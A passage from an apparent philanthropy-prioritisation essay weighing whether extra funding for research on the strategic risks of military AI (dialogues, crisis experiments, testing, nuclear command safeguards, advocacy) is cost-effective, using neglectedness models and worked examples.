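MacAskill and colleagues use the case where results grow in direct proportion to spending to show that a small budget isn't always a reason to give. The curve for GiveWell comes from *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, which also reports that Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns to its grants. The square root may fit military AI best, because Cotton-Barratt cites a study in which young scientific fields followed this pattern and mature fields followed the logarithmic one. However, the study measured progress by counting leading researchers, which is an uncertain measure.

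The formula still works for a young field if someone estimates what doubling that field's budget would do, rather than assuming that doubling any budget solves a similar share of the problem. Doubling a $1 million budget buys far less than doubling a $100 million one.

Returns on extra funding may even rise at first. Officials from rival states are unlikely to trust each other after one meeting, and participants in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had met 14 times by 2026. 80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are more common within organisations than across whole fields. A donor with $500,000 might therefore achieve more by supporting one dialogue for five years than five dialogues for one year each.

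Spending in other categories may already cover much of the problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which receives little dedicated funding but where general medical research has probably produced most of the progress. This objection is convincing for ordinary malfunctions of military AI, which armed forces have their own reasons to fix, and partly convincing for false alarms, which nuclear specialists have studied for decades. It is least convincing for encounters between two countries' autonomous drones, because neither AI safety laboratories nor weapons testers have much reason to work out, for example, which radio frequency a navy should use to announce that it has lost control of a drone boat.

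Karnofsky noticed that a subject can get a lot of one kind of work and little of another, such as plenty of academic research but few think-tank proposals. Military AI is a good example, with plenty of legal research on autonomous weapons but few draft rules for drones at sea. A single total for "military AI" would hide this difference.

Outsiders also lack classified information and, often, influence. They can partly make up for this by bringing in people who have both, as the CNAS workshop did. Founders Pledge suggests that military AI may be easier to raise with policymakers than AI safety in general, because it obviously matters to national security, though being able to raise a subject with policymakers doesn't mean influencing them. Lacking security clearances matters least for work on agreements between rivals, because both sides have to read those agreements.

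Research on risks may also help the people who build weapons. Lee answers a similar worry about AI safety by comparing how much each budget would grow. If his letter added $1 billion both to alignment and to the development of more powerful AI, alignment funding would grow five- to tenfold and development funding by at most 0.5 per cent. For military AI, even if an extra $10 million for risk reduction added another $10 million to the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026, that budget would grow by less than 0.1 per cent.

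The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because an idea can be worth far more than it cost. For example, a published method for recognising camouflaged tanks could solve a problem that has kept a weapon out of service. Funders can avoid most of this danger by supporting work that gives weapons developers little help, such as dialogue or studies of how officers respond to bad advice.

Finally, the field may not have enough people to use more money well. The newsletter The Counterfactual argued in 2026 that even the AI safety field, which has a few thousand people, could not absorb billions of dollars in research funding. Perhaps 30 to 100 people work on the strategic risks of military AI, so doubling the budget quickly could mostly raise salaries or draw specialists away from other nuclear work. In the worked example, military AI loses its advantage if less than 40 per cent of the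 new money produces additional work.

The newsletter also identifies a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave away $140 million in a year with three investigators, or about $47 million each. At that pace, a $250,000 grant for a dialogue would take up scarce investigator time. In the discussion of *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a summary of more than 25 conversations in early 2024, one participant gives this as a reason a large funder might pass over nuclear security, and suggests that medium-sized donors specialise in it. If so, part of the neglect is due to a shortage of grantmakers rather than the quality of the projects.

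### Different choices for different decision-makers

A philanthropist has to consider how other funders will react. Cotton-Barratt assumes in his basic model that they won't, but he notes that a grant may attract more money by showing that a field is worthwhile, or lead others to give less. Suppose that for every dollar a donor gives to military AI, another foundation moves 70 cents elsewhere. The field gains only 30 cents, and the value of the other 70 depends on what they achieve in their new use. Donors therefore have the most effect on projects that nobody else would fund. Unofficial dialogues often qualify, since a government can't easily pay for talks that are supposed to be independent of it. They are also cheap. Those that Founders Pledge supported in 2025 received $40,000 to $250,000 each.

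A public research agency should count benefits and costs to society as a whole, including the money of other funders. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with nuclear fusion. He assumes $5 billion of research a year, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from success, and an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold:

benefit per dollar = 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6) = $22

An agency could make the same calculation for research on AI in crises, but it would have to put a value on a small reduction in the chance of war, which is much harder than pricing electricity. The agency also has a reason to fund this research that the formula leaves out, since universities that depend on defence money need another source to study the failures of military AI independently.

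The size of the field is nearly irrelevant to a defence ministry, which has already decided to buy the weapons and controls the classified data, test ranges and officers that outsiders lack. It mainly has to decide how much testing each system needs before use. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, proposes basing trust on clear claims, evidence and accountability. A ministry could require a contractor to state how often a system fails under jamming, and have independent testers check the answer. Some measures cost almost nothing, such as declaring that uncrewed ships will follow existing safety rules, and more money won't help if the ministry is unwilling to make the declaration.

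Ministries have little reason to pay for work on strategic stability, so legislators may have to require it or give it to another department.

For a researcher choosing a topic, personal fit can outweigh everything else in the formula. 80,000 Hours estimates that top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person, while military AI and pandemics differed only 2.5-fold in the example. A nuclear historian who reads Russian should probably not retrain as a machine-learning engineer just because AI safety has better funding, nor should a virologist move to arms control just because it has less. Fit matters less to donors, because their money is equally useful whatever their talents.

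### What kinds of work to fund

The objections apply more strongly to some kinds of work than to others.

| Work | Favoured if | Weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the field | Better totals could change where money goes | Funders would make the same grants anyway |
| Crisis experiments | Officers' use of AI advice is a major source of danger | Armed forces already have the answers, or new models soon make the results obsolete |
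| Independent testing | Malfunctions and false alarms are the main danger | The danger comes from weapons that work well |
| Nuclear command and control | Governments would adopt specific safeguards | Researchers only describe known dangers again |
| Dialogue | Both sides fear an accidental war | One side sees an advantage in uncertainty |
| Advocacy | Public pressure can move the main military powers | Those powers can ignore or block the result |

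Measuring the field is the easiest of these to justify, because it is cheap and the argument from neglectedness depends on it. Suppose a donor has $1 million and thinks it equally likely that an extra million for military AI would prevent 72 deaths or 14. The average is 43, which is more than the 29 for pandemics, so the donor chooses military AI. If a study first showed which figure was right, the donor would switch to pandemics if it were 14, and the expected number of deaths prevented would rise to about 50. That gain is worth roughly $170,000 to this donor, while two months of a researcher's time would cost about $33,000. A study of budgets could not establish how tractable the work is, though, so it would capture only part of the gain.

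Crisis experiments with officers are the next easiest to defend, if an armed force agrees to take part. They don't need a rival's consent and could produce a clear result within a few years. The case for independent testing is also strong, but philanthropists can do little of it themselves. They could pay experts to scrutinise test budgets or propose standards, while governments pay for the tests.

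Even a small reduction in risk is valuable in nuclear command and control because the stakes are high. Published work already describes the dangers in some detail, so the next grant would probably do more good if it paid engineers and former officers to design safeguards and find out whether a ministry would use them.

Dialogue depends most on what governments want. CNAS (2021) argues for confidence-building measures because all countries share an interest in preventing inadvertent war. That shared interest is a good reason to expect progress on lost drones and false alarms, but not on preventing a state from carrying out a planned first strike.

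Military AI already gets plenty of diplomatic attention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* how talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025 and how the General Assembly agreed to further exchanges on military AI in 2026. More campaigning in those forums seems likely to add little while the United States and Russia oppose a treaty. Domestic advocacy may be more promising. The Counterfactual blames the Maven software for a strike that killed 120 children in the Iranian city of Minab, and argues that the software worked as designed and that only legislation could have required more human oversight. Even if that account is wrong, a legislature can set rules for its own armed forces without Russia's agreement.

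Timing is one reason to start some of this work soon. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for working early, and on risks that may arrive early, because more people will probably work on the later ones. Armed forces are already using military AI, so the case for funding work on its risks early is stronger than for a danger decades away. But early work can go out of date. An experiment on one language model may be obsolete within a year, while rules for avoiding collisions between ships could remain useful through many generations of software.
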